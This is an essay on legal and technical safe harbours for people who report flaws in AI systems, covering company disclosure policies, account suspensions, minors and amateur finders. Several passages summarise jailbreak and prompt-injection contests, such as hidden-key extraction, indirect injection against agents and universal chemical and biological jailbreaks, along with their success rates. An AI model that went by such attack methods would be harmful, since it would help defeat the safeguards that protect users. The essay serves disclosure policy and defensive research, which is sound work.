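Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to decide who gets research access. A company could leave the decision to universities or non-profits. Each institution would have its own keys to the company's systems, so the company could trace any misuse to the institution that had approved the user. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but commit to published criteria, a deadline for answering applications and, ideally, independent review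 of appeals.

They mostly acknowledge the gaps in their proposal. They wrote it with American law in mind, and a company's promise covers only civil claims. They believe the benefits of wider access outweigh the risk of misuse, but they did not measure that risk, and they call for more evidence on how the two compare.

### HackerOne's standard clause

In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard clause called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It supplements the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 for ordinary security research. Customers can adopt either or both.

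The older standard protects people who access a computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* drops "solely" and adds "unintended outcome" to what a researcher may investigate. A person checking whether a hiring model discriminates against older applicants clearly fits the new definition, though she might not have fitted the old one. She must still design the test to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

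A company that adopts the statement treats such research on its own AI systems as authorised. It exempts the research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue or report the researcher. If a third party takes legal action, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith, but only if she asks and the company has the relevant information. HackerOne says the definition may not cover conduct such as withholding findings until someone pays or copying an AI system to build a competing product.

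The protection covers research "reported to us while this program is active". This could leave out a researcher who tests a model for a month and finds no flaws to report. She would be wise to send a short note of her results anyway.

The statement also does not name anyone to judge good faith. HackerOne advises its customers not to decide this alone, but to try to agree with the researcher and, if they cannot, to look to best practice in the field. It also advises them not to withdraw protection retroactively. These are good principles, but HackerOne provides no arbitrator, and a researcher would have to persuade a court that guidance outside the statement helps explain what the company promised.

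HackerOne tells companies that clear authorisation may also benefit them under some privacy laws, by helping to distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach they must report. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) accuses AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. HackerOne lists this policy paper among the recommendations behind its AI standard, but its statement does not mention account suspensions. A company that has exempted research from its terms would have trouble justifying a ban for breaking them, but it has not promised to prevent automated bans or lift them afterwards.

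HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic, General Motors and others as customers, but did not name any company as an adopter. New programmes get the 2022 standard by default, but a company has to switch on the AI standard itself. The fields for both standards are empty in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, which does not settle whether Anthropic has adopted either. A finder can look for the safe-harbour badge on a company's HackerOne page, but should still check which products are in scope, because adopting the clause does not add products to the scope.

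### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI has moved furthest towards the 2024 proposal. As of November 2025, its bounty rules extend its safe harbour to research on "model issues", its term for jailbreaks, harmful answers and similar failures. OpenAI does not generally pay for these reports, but it still protects researchers who follow its rules from legal action.

To qualify for the protection, researchers must use only their own accounts, report promptly and keep the details of vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. If the bounty rules conflict with another agreement, the bounty rules prevail. OpenAI decides a finding's priority and reward at its "sole discretion". Its safety bounty follows the same rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek.

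OpenAI bases its policy on disclose.io, a project that offers free legal wording for disclosure programmes. In disclose.io's *Safe Harbor* template, a company treats research under its policy as authorised, gives up claims against researchers for bypassing technology controls, and exempts the research from conflicting terms. A company can change the template before publishing it, so a researcher should rely on the version on the company's page.

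Anthropic offers less. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives the company "final and sole discretion" over whether someone is acting in good faith, as it did when Longpre and colleagues reviewed it. Anthropic will generally presume good faith if the person follows its guidelines, and it promises not to take legal action. But it does not waive its other terms or offer to help if someone else sues.

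The policy also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but its safe harbour covers research that follows the policy, so someone who reports one may have no clear promise of protection. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence. Its bug bounty terms of May 2026 repeat the discretion clause.

Anthropic has two practices that help researchers. If it changes its policy, the old version still applies to vulnerabilities already disclosed. Its bug bounty also requires testers to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to their requests. This lets Anthropic tell registered testers' traffic from everyone else's, which is most of what it would need to avoid suspending testers by mistake.

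The February 2025 version of Google's general reward rules contains no promise not to sue researchers. Google tells them that their testing must not break any law. It also advises them to create a separate account for testing, because it cannot guarantee that it will restore any account it disables because of the testing. This advice is candid and useful, but a technical safe harbour would instead protect researchers' accounts.

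Google has said its usual practice of working with good-faith researchers applies to AI. It also points to its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. A researcher who has jailbroken a model may be able to use the exception to argue that she did not break Google's rules, but it is weaker than a promise not to sue. Google's AI bounty has its own rules, which researchers should read before they start.

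| Text | Research on jailbreaks | Test of good faith | Conflict with other terms | Suspended accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne standard | Covered | A general definition | Limited exemption | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Covers security research on listed products | Meta's sole discretion | Limited waiver | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Covered, usually without payment | Compliance with its rules of engagement | Bounty rules prevail | Had an appeals process in 2024 |
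| Anthropic | Excluded from the policy | Anthropic's sole discretion | No waiver | Not mentioned |
| Google general rules | No safe harbour | None stated | Scientific exception in its AI policy | No guarantee of restoration |

A company that has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has also made commitments under that code, so an outside evaluator in Europe should read it alongside the company's own policy.

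### The case against

Companies worry that abusers will claim to be researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a false claim achieves very little, because the company can still block the account and its promise depends on what the person did. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to plan a crime has not met the conditions. Longpre and colleagues make this argument, borrowing from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media, and it seems right.

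The worry is more serious with a technical safe harbour, because a working account is what the abuser wants. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts in a month, 100 of which belong to genuine researchers, and everybody appeals. A reviewer who wrongly believes 2 per cent of the other 9,900 will restore 198 abusers' accounts, more than the number of researchers. If only people who had registered their research beforehand could appeal, and 100 abusers had registered, the same reviewer would restore about two abusers' accounts.

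Registration is therefore a sensible part of the 2024 proposal, though it gives researchers somewhat less freedom. Someone who finds a flaw by accident will not have registered beforehand. Someone investigating the company's own conduct may not want to tell the company in advance, which is a good reason to let a university or other independent body hold the registration form.

Another objection is that a company cannot tell a user's intent from a chat log. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have therefore made good-faith work harder. In response, it created a pilot scheme that gives trusted defenders early access to its most capable models.

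But a company can use more than the log to judge intent. It can ask whether the person described the project in advance, stayed within it, stopped when real data appeared and reported the result promptly. A dishonest person could do all of this and keep a copy of the jailbreak, but they would have told the company about the technique and probably given their name, so this would be a bad approach for most abusers.

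This reply is weakest where a single successful answer could do great harm. If a model gives someone detailed help with a biological weapon, reporting the flaw quickly does not take the information back. Companies can reasonably vet people before they test models on such subjects, and give much wider protection to research on bias, privacy or ordinary jailbreaks.

One objection is that companies already run programmes for vetted researchers, and that these are enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first selected applicant who could use one universal jailbreak to get the model to answer all five biological safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent, though still private, and raised the reward to $50,000. Anthropic pays accepted participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak.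 Google said in 2024 that it planned grants for chosen researchers to study jailbreaks and other flaws outside its bounty.

Such programmes can pay for difficult work and provide access that no company would give the public. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards, it needed OpenAI to switch off some protections and suspend the usual account bans, which a safe harbour would not have achieved.

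However, the company chooses the people and usually the question they study. OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers. According to CyberScoop, it commissions work at its own discretion and may ask some members for as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees improved the chances of getting access, and that some applicants never heard back. That is hearsay, but a company has an obvious incentive to prefer friendly testers, even if it never acts on that incentive.

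A company can therefore use selected-researcher programmes to answer questions it already has, but it needs a safe harbour to hear from people it would not have chosen, including those who find a flaw by accident.

### A suspended account

Suppose a university linguist wants to know whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Welsh as in English. She plans to send 2,000 prompts from her own account over two weeks. On the fourth day, after 600 prompts and six successful jailbreaks, an automated filter suspends the account.

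The company has a legal safe harbour that covers her research, so it does not sue. She can send it the six examples if she saved them outside the account. But she cannot finish the study, and six successes in 600 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.2 per cent. She also cannot check whether a later fix works. If she used the same account for other projects, those stop too. Opening a new account may be difficult, and it may be legally risky if the company has personally told her to stay away.

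Under the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues outline, she would have filed a form before sending the first prompt, giving her name, her university, the key or account she planned to use, the forbidden subjects she meant to test and her timetable. The filter might still flag her, but staff would find the form and check whether she belonged to a recognised research institution, whether her prompts matched the plan, and whether she had broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing a vulnerability without notice. If she passed these checks, they could exempt the account from the usual penalty.

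The company could also suspend her if it were still concerned, but would then have to contact her university or supervisor and explain why. She could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps 30 days. Even if she won, the company might have changed the model by then, and she might have to discard her first 600 results and start again. Temporarily restricting only the riskiest subjects would do less damage to her work.

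The arrangement would help the linguist much more than the photo restorer. The company could suspend the restorer immediately if she had not registered, and even if she had, she would fail the check for a recognised institution, however carefully she had tested the model.

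## Finders who are minors

The photo restorer and the linguist are adults, so a company that wants their help can make an agreement with them directly. A 15-year-old can find the same flaws, but she may be too young to accept the company's rules, collect its reward or open an account. Companies set each of these limits separately, and a minor who runs into one may wrongly assume nobody wants her report.

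### Five questions about age

When a company says someone is too young to take part, it may mean too young to use the product, test it, report a flaw in it, receive payment, or agree to confidentiality. These activities carry different risks, so a single age limit does not suit them all.

OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, or the age their country requires for consent, and anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian. Testing goes beyond ordinary use because testers deliberately try to make the product misbehave and may see other people's data or disturbing material. Meta and Microsoft accept testers from the age of 14 if minors first get a parent's permission. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, sets the minimum age at 16 in its *Security Research Agreement*.

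Reporting a flaw is the least risky step, because the minor has already seen the flaw and can describe it without further access to the system. Yet companies often apply the same age rule to testing and reporting. JPMorgan Chase removes anyone it finds to be under 14 from its disclosure programme, and applies the programme's terms even to reports that arrive by email. Microsoft treats anyone who submits a vulnerability as having accepted its bounty terms, even a 12-year-old whom those terms bar from taking part.

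Platforms' rules for minors differ most on payment. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, researchers can be paid only once they are 18 or have reached the local age of majority, although Bugcrowd may make exceptions for minors at its Bug Bash events. Researchers forfeit rewards they leave unclaimed for six months, so a 16-year-old cannot wait until adulthood to collect. One passage reserves the reward for the "first eligible person" to report an unknown issue, so an adult who reported the same flaw a week after the 16-year-old might receive the money. These terms matter for AI because OpenAI runs both of its bug bounties on Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

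HackerOne lets minors take part from the age of 13 if they disclose in writing that they are minors and a parent or guardian accepts the terms for them. Other parts of the terms suit teenagers badly. For example, everyone who registers declares that they are self-employed, a sole proprietor, or an employee or agent of a business.

Young finders are most likely to overlook the confidentiality terms. Bugcrowd's terms bind everyone who registers a username. Unless a programme's own rules differ, researchers may not publish any submission without the programme owner's consent, including duplicates and reports that turn out to be out of scope. They also assign the rights in their results to Bugcrowd. A 16-year-old may therefore give up the right to publish a discovery even though she cannot be paid for it.

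| Organisation | Minimum age to use its products | Minimum age for its bounty or platform | Payment to a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 or the national minimum; parent's permission under 18 | None of its own; Bugcrowd's terms apply | Generally none |
| Anthropic | 18 for the consumer version of Claude | None stated; HackerOne's terms apply to accounts there | Possible through HackerOne |
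| Google | Usually 13 for an account without parental supervision | None stated in February 2025; local law may restrict entry | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Varies by product | 14, with a parent's permission | May go to the parent |
| Meta | 13 for Facebook and Instagram in most countries | 14, with a parent's permission | Not stated |
| HackerOne | 13, with a parent's agreement | 13; a customer may set its own rules | Possible, with identity documents |
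| Bugcrowd | None in its disclosure terms | None in its disclosure terms | From 18 or local majority, with rare exceptions |

Companies change these age limits. When Google launched its bounty programme in 2010, it said the programme was "not open to minors". Microsoft once lowered its minimum age to 13, but the terms it updated on 20 November 2026 set it at 14.

### Consent, contracts, privacy and crime

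A minor's agreement may have no effect without a parent's consent. In Germany, a contract that a child aged seven to 17 makes without that consent generally takes effect only if the parent approves it afterwards. The main exception is agreements that give the child only a legal advantage, such as a simple gift. A bounty probably doesn't qualify, because it comes with duties as well as money.

In California, a person can usually cancel a valid contract made as a minor, either before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, though there are exceptions. A company that shares a dangerous secret with a 16-year-old therefore cannot rely on a non-disclosure agreement as much as it could with an adult. A minor who cancels the agreement must still obey other laws, such as those protecting any personal data they have seen.

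Children's privacy law mainly restricts what the company may do. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers commercial online services that are aimed at children or whose operators know they are dealing with a child under 13. These operators must generally get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. Secuna, a bug bounty platform, pays finders of any age, but children under 13 must claim their rewards through a parent. Secuna's *Security Researchers* gives this law as the reason.

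The law does not stop the company from fixing a flaw that a child reports. An operator may use a child's email address without prior consent to answer a single request, if it promptly deletes the address and does not contact the child again. The company can thank the child and tell her to stop testing in that one reply.

The age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales is ten, so prosecutors can charge a 15-year-old under the Computer Misuse Act. Parental permission would not be a defence, because parents cannot authorise access to somebody else's computer.

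### A gap in the safe harbours

A legal safe harbour may include an age limit. Meta promises not to sue people who follow its bounty terms, which require them to be at least 14. A 13-year-old may therefore be allowed to use Instagram without being covered by this main promise. Meta's separate assurance about accidental or good-faith violations might cover a child who never saw the age rule, but Meta could argue that it does not cover one who read the rule and carried on.

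The rules of OpenAI's security bounty do not mention age, but they tell researchers to follow "any other relevant agreements". A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT without her parents' permission breaks OpenAI's terms of use, whatever she types. The bounty rules override agreements that conflict with them, but because they do not mention age, they do not obviously conflict with the age limit in the terms.

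Anthropic reserves the consumer version of Claude for adults, so the problem affects every minor who uses it. Its disclosure policy has no age limit and so does not expressly exclude a 16-year-old who finds a vulnerability. But she was not supposed to have the account, Anthropic does not waive its other terms, and it alone decides whether she acted in good faith.

These companies seem unlikely to sue a child who reports a flaw quickly. She is more likely to lose her account, or to read the rules and decide not to report. A company could address this with one sentence promising that a finder's age, or a false statement about it, will not by itself void her legal protection if she stops and reports promptly, though the company could still close her account.

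### Young finders who reported

The best-known young finder is Dylan, an American schoolboy who began working with Microsoft's security team at 13. Microsoft's *Rising star* recounts that he learned to program with Scratch, a visual language for making simple games, and was reading the code behind educational websites by about age ten. He got into some trouble for unlocking games on school computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's youngest security researcher started collaboration with the company at just 13*.

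During the Covid-19 pandemic, Dylan's school stopped pupils from creating their own chats in Microsoft Teams. Jacobs writes in *Meet the 17-year-old who helped change Microsoft's bug bounty program* that Dylan spent months looking for a way round the restriction and found a vulnerability that let him take control of any Teams group. After he reported it, Microsoft opened its bounty to 13-year-olds. He and Microsoft sometimes disagreed about how severe his findings were. In one case, his explanation of a flaw in Microsoft's Authenticator Broker service persuaded the company to widen the scope of its bounty.

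By the summer of 2025 he was 17 and had filed 20 reports in a single summer, compared with six in all the years before. Tom's Hardware reports that he came third in a Microsoft hacking competition in April 2025.

As Infopackets' *Microsoft Praises Teenager for Security Research* points out, everything known about Dylan comes from Microsoft, and reporters seem to have thought it inappropriate to check the details because of his age. The story is also good publicity for the company. Still, Microsoft did change its rules because a child they would have excluded had sent it a serious report. The current minimum age of 14 would again exclude a child as young as he was then.

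Microsoft's *A Man of Action* (2022) describes a more anxious first report. Callum Carney was a 16-year-old student in Britain when he reported a flaw in a website, and a link he had forgotten to change revealed which college he attended. The company that hosted the site belonged to the college, and its staff asked to meet him. He feared serious consequences and talked to his mother before agreeing. The company offered him a job, and he still worked there six years later. Microsoft rightly presents this as a success, but Carney could not have known how the meeting would go when he agreed to it.

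In January 2019, a 14-year-old in Arizona found that someone making a group FaceTime call could listen through another person's iPhone before that person answered. His mother tried for about a week to alert Apple through several channels. Apple switched off group calls only after other people had publicised the flaw. It later credited the boy and contributed towards his education. Apple's bug bounty was then open only by invitation, and a parent had no obvious way to submit an urgent report.

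In 2013 PayPal told a 17-year-old in Germany that he was too young for a reward after he reported a flaw in its website. He published the details. PayPal said that another researcher had already reported the same flaw, which would have disqualified him at any age. By giving his age as the reason, PayPal made a routine rejection look like a penalty for being young.

All four cases concern ordinary software. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a minor reporting a prompt injection, or any other flaw in a model, to an AI company. This is only weak evidence that minors do not report such flaws, because companies rarely publish the ages of people who send them reports, and a teenager on an adults-only service has a good reason not to mention her age.

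### A hypothetical school chatbot

Suppose a school in England gives its pupils a chatbot that answers questions about homework and timetables. A small supplier built it on a model rented from a larger company. A 15-year-old asks which room her extra maths lesson is in. The chatbot tells her, then names three other pupils who have extra lessons and gives the reasons, including one boy's medical condition.

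She repeats the question to make sure she has understood, and stops after the chatbot names two more pupils. The chatbot has a vulnerability, and because she has read other pupils' data, there has also been an incident.

She can undermine her report before she writes it. If she types in her classmates' names to see what else comes up, her access becomes much harder to describe as accidental. She may also post a screenshot in a group chat to warn her friends, which would spread the boy's medical details further than the chatbot did. She should instead write down the time, her exact question and the kinds of information that appeared, without copying the information itself.

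Next she has to choose whom to tell. The company that trained the model may have the best-known reporting form, but it probably cannot see the school's records or change the supplier's product. The supplier may have no form. The school is the sensible choice, because it can switch the chatbot off that afternoon. In a short message to a teacher, which her father reads first, she says that an ordinary question revealed information about other pupils, that she tried it twice and has stopped, and that she has kept no copies.

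The teacher may think she has done something wrong, because "I got the chatbot to show me private records" sounds like a confession to someone who knows nothing about disclosure. The teacher could also mistake the message for a complaint about homework software and leave it until after the holidays. British data protection law normally gives the school 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The school therefore needs to pass the message quickly to the person responsible for data protection.

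That person turns off the chatbot's access to pupil records and contacts the supplier. The supplier needs the question, the time and perhaps a conversation ID, but not the girl's name. If the school forwards her whole message, a company she has never dealt with will learn who she is and may send her questions or legal threats.

The supplier's engineer then tries to reproduce the leak. If he uses an administrator's account, he may see nothing wrong, because an administrator is entitled to see every pupil's records. He needs a test account with a pupil's permissions and invented records. Age settings can cause a similar problem on consumer products. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reports that ChatGPT automatically applies additional safeguards to users who say they are under 18. A triager using an adult's account may therefore be testing different behaviour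 from what a teenager saw.

If the engineer cannot reproduce the leak, the supplier should check its own logs rather than ask the girl to try a few more questions. The engineer may be tempted to ask her because it is quick and she would probably enjoy helping, but he would be asking a child to look at more of her classmates' private data.

The logs show that the chatbot retrieves records through a single account that can read the whole database, and that the supplier relied on instructions to the model to keep pupils' information separate. Better instructions might make the leak less frequent, but a proper fix is to check which pupil is asking before any records reach the model, and to retrieve only that pupil's records.

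The school and the supplier may have other reasons to keep the matter quiet. If the larger company is OpenAI, for example, its *Business Terms* prohibit customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent, and from sending it personal information about children under 13 or the applicable age of digital consent. If nobody asked the parents, or the database includes 11-year-olds, the girl's report may also expose a breach of contract. The school should still assess whether it has to tell the affected families, and the supplier should warn other schools that use the product.

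If the supplier credits her by name in a public notice, her classmates will learn that she read their records, and strangers will learn where she goes to school. If the notice credits nobody, she may feel that the adults took her report and forgot about her. The head teacher could write her a private letter describing what she did, which she could later show to a university or employer. The supplier could thank "a pupil" now and offer to add her name when she is 18, if she still wants that.

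### Inclusion and protection

The strongest reason to accept reports from minors is that they already know about the flaws, and refusing their reports leaves the company unaware of them. Teenagers also use products in ways that adult testers may not think of. If a company has different safeguards for minors, teenagers may be the first to notice when those safeguards fail.

Companies should still not recruit minors for every kind of testing. The page for Anthropic's jailbreak bounty on biological threats states no minimum age, although Anthropic chooses the participants and can turn a minor away. It would be better to say that the programme is for adults. A 15-year-old should not have to read instructions for causing an epidemic in order to earn a reward, and the non-disclosure agreement might not bind her. Nobody should invite a minor to test for illegal imagery either.

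Exploitation is a less obvious risk because the work can look like a hobby. A bounty hunter may spend weeks on a flaw and receive nothing if someone else reports it first. Microsoft also takes a permanent, royalty-free licence to use submissions, including in marketing. These terms are normal for adults who can judge whether the work is worthwhile, but a child may need a parent to notice that she is losing sleep or neglecting her schoolwork.

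Payment can also encourage a young finder to keep testing. Microsoft's standard award for a critical vulnerability is $5,000 for a complete report and $500 for an incomplete one, and Microsoft may pay more if the finder supplies a working attack within 90 days. Google's rule is better for minors because they can stop early without losing most of the money. Google tells people to report a potential problem as soon as they discover it, and its panel bases the reward on the greatest possible impact, even if the finder could not fully analyse it.

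A parent can usually collect the reward, but Microsoft adds it to the parent's taxable income, and a child whose parent is hostile or absent may have no one to sign the form. Bugcrowd may also ask researchers to verify their identity with a selfie and a passport or driving licence. These checks make sense when a company is sending money abroad, but they aren't needed to read a child's report.

Companies also differ on publicity. Microsoft may name people who receive bounties unless they ask it not to, while Anthropic asks permission first and Google lists only people who make their profiles public. The report itself can also identify the finder. Reports about Google's Chrome browser become public automatically 14 weeks after Google closes the bug as fixed, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A teenager should keep her name, school and usual username out of the text. Both the parents'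 and the child's consent matter, since a proud parent may agree to publicity that the child would rather avoid.

### Accepting a report without asking for more

It makes sense to accept reports from people of any age and keep stricter limits for invited testing, payment and publicity. A company could do this as follows:

1. The form asks what happened before it asks who the finder is. It has an optional box for people under 18, but does not require a date of birth, a school or an identity document. It asks finders not to attach other people's data or illegal images.
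2. A member of staff replies promptly, thanks the finder and tells her that she has done enough. The reply asks her to stop testing, keep no private data and tell an adult she trusts. This will usually be a parent, but it could be a teacher or another relative if home is unsafe.
3. Staff reproduce the flaw themselves on accounts with the same age settings. If they fail, they may ask what she remembers, but not ask her to try again.
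4. All messages go through the company's official channel, where at least two members of staff can see them. Nobody moves the conversation to a private chat.
5. The company asks for a parent's consent before it pays the finder, names her or invites her to do further work. It does not make her sign a non-disclosure agreement in order to report. It explains in plain words why publishing early could hurt people and gives her a date when she can expect an answer.
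6. At the end, someone tells her whether the company fixed the flaw and gives her a private record of her contribution. Public credit remains optional and she can ask for it later.

Staff also need to know what to do when a young finder makes a threat, for example that she will publish everything unless the company pays by Friday. OpenAI withdraws its safe harbour from people who make threats, and Microsoft may exclude them permanently. Companies need such rules because extortion does happen. But HackerOne has told a US Senate committee that "immature researchers" sometimes ask for money rudely or even threateningly, and that mediation can often calm the situation. A company could explain once that it cannot negotiate under a threat, and let her withdraw it before deciding that she is an extortionist.

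This process will lose some information, because a minor who follows the advice will stop after two attempts, while an adult might run 200 more and show that the flaw is worse than it first seemed. For most flaws, the company can make those attempts itself, and it has logs that no outsider can see. If it needs the minor's help, it can ask for her parents' permission and give her an account that contains only invented data, with a written limit on what she should try.

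## Finders who are not professionals

Age is a poor guide to skill. Dylan was 13 when he found a serious flaw in Microsoft Teams that most adults could not have found. Adult amateurs, who neither test systems for a living nor have training in it, face none of the age limits, but they may not know whether they have found a flaw or how to prove it. Whether a company should welcome their reports depends on how often amateurs find real flaws and how much time their mistaken reports waste.

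### What plain language makes easier

The photo restorer had to work out how a damaged file could make a program run an attacker's code, but a jailbreak may not require any such analysis. The user types a request in ordinary language, reads the answer, rewords the request and tries again. She can often see at once when the model has done something it shouldn't.

In HackAPrompt, a public contest in 2023, the organisers hid a key in a model's instructions and told the model to keep it secret. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that several teams extracted the key with a prompt of just two tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Anyone could have typed that prompt, though the teams still had to think of it.

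Other flaws require more expertise. Aonan Guan's attack on GitHub agents and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent both depended on detailed knowledge of ordinary software. Even after a simple jailbreak, an amateur may be unable to tell whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous or nonsense.

Strong safeguards also raise the skill needed to find flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes tests of filters that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to one version. They found five attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, but no single jailbreak got answers to all eight as full as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that version, with substantial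 effort and automated tools.

### Who succeeds in public contests

The HackAPrompt competition offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries, who wrote more than 600,000 prompts. In each of its ten challenges, entrants had to make a model reveal a hidden key or print a set phrase when its instructions told it to do something else, such as translate a sentence. Entrants solved nine of the challenges within a few days, although the organisers had thought their instructions were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

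About 7.7 per cent of the 560,000 prompts on the contest's practice page worked. Of the prompts entrants submitted for scoring, 83 per cent worked, which is unsurprising because people could test them first. These figures don't measure the share of people who succeeded. The practice prompts are anonymous, so the 43,000 that worked could have come from thousands of beginners or a few dozen persistent experts.

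Slightly more is known about the winners, four of whom co-wrote the paper and list affiliations with universities in Sofia, Milan, New York and Arizona. Some contestants built software to share prompts within a team, test them in bulk and shorten them automatically. Technical skill probably helped at the top of the leaderboard, where shorter prompts scored higher, but it may have mattered much less for someone who stopped after solving the first three challenges.

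Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, held one in March and April 2025. Entrants tried to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

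Indirect prompt injections worked in 27 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 6 per cent. Entrants on Gray Swan's platform had the simulated tools and could see immediately whether an attack had worked. Outside a contest, an attacker would have to find out which documents an agent reads and what its accounts can do, so these results don't show that amateurs can easily plant hidden text in the real world.

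Gray Swan's contest is also weak evidence of amateur skill because one caption in the paper describes the entrants as "expert red-teamers". If that is accurate, the results mostly show what experts can do. Even among 2,000 entrants, a few professionals could have produced most of the successes. If 100 entrants were professionals who succeeded 500 times each, they would account for 50,000 of the 62,000 successes, leaving the other 1,900 people with about six each.

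Amateurs do have one advantage, because many attacks are reusable. Some are templates in which a person replaces only the forbidden request. One template succeeded for 58 per cent of the prohibited behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. An amateur who finds such a template on a forum can discover that it works on a product its inventor never tried. Her report would be useful to the product's maker, even though she could not have devised the attack.

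Gray Swan has continued to run these events. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week public bounty on agents in real products. Organisers could learn a lot about amateurs by asking entrants about their experience and publishing the success rate for each level of experience.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge in which anyone could try to make a protected version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. Four entrants then did, but only one, a two-person team, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

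Anthropic counts 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question. Either every participant passed it or the count leaves out people who tried and failed, so the success rate among all entrants is unclear. Valen Tagliabue, the first person to clear all eight levels, already had experience as one of the HackAPrompt winners. Anthropic does not describe the other winners' backgrounds.

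### Teenagers who audit AI

Studies of teenagers are much smaller, but the researchers know who took part. AI auditing means testing a system repeatedly with different inputs to learn how it behaves and whom it might harm.

In two-hour workshops for *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in Google's search bar. All the teenagers succeeded. They logged 32 attempts as successful, and the researchers agreed with every one.

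That perfect record is less impressive because an output counted as broken if the teenager thought it was wrong, disagreed with it or believed it could hurt someone. The finds were mostly misinformation, bias, unsuitable content and poor-quality images, and none was a security vulnerability. The teenagers were also not typical, since the researchers recruited partly through science and technology clubs and about 15 of the 17 had some computing experience.

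The study is better evidence that amateurs know things professional testers may not. One girl who crochets saw that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches, and another who knew a lot about sharks noticed that the image generator had drawn the wrong species. Others tried slang that only people their age were using. After a 15-minute lesson on bias, the share of prompts about race, gender and other aspects of identity rose from 11 to 48 per cent. A little guidance evidently changes what people look for, but it may also narrow their attention to the examples they have just seen.

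In *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025), 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 examined the image model behind TikTok's filters over two weeks, using accounts and devices that the organisers supplied. One boy tested the model on a photograph of a Black woman. It turned her into a white woman when he entered the prompt "tennis player" and into a Black man when he entered "basketball player".

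In the first week, most pairs ran only about 30 tests, too few to support firm conclusions. In the second week, the whole group worked together on 1,200 tests, which combined 25 occupations with four kinds of prompt and 12 photographs, and then analysed the results in small groups. The researchers examined the same images separately and reached similar conclusions about race, gender and age, though their counts differed slightly from the teenagers'.

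The teenagers chose the occupations and thought to look for age bias, which professional audits rarely examine. However, a researcher worded the final hypothesis, and the researchers supplied the photographs and the spreadsheet. The study is therefore evidence of what beginners can do when experts organise the work, and the same should not be expected of a teenager working alone. The experts also had trouble with parts of the task. They agreed about changes in skin tone only half the time and had to replace that category.

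### What bad reports cost

Curl is a free tool and software library for transferring data. Its small team had paid for vulnerability reports since 2019, but stopped at the end of January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the developers blamed the rewards for attracting invented and AI-written reports. They announced that from February people could report bugs through GitHub but would not be paid.

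Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, explained the decision to end its bug bounty in a post that the Linux news site LWN quotes in *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*. He wrote that bad reports took a "serious mental toll" and were sometimes slow to disprove. He also suspected many reporters of bad faith, because they exaggerated their findings and argued at length but rarely helped to improve curl. He had asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did not work well because they could open new accounts.

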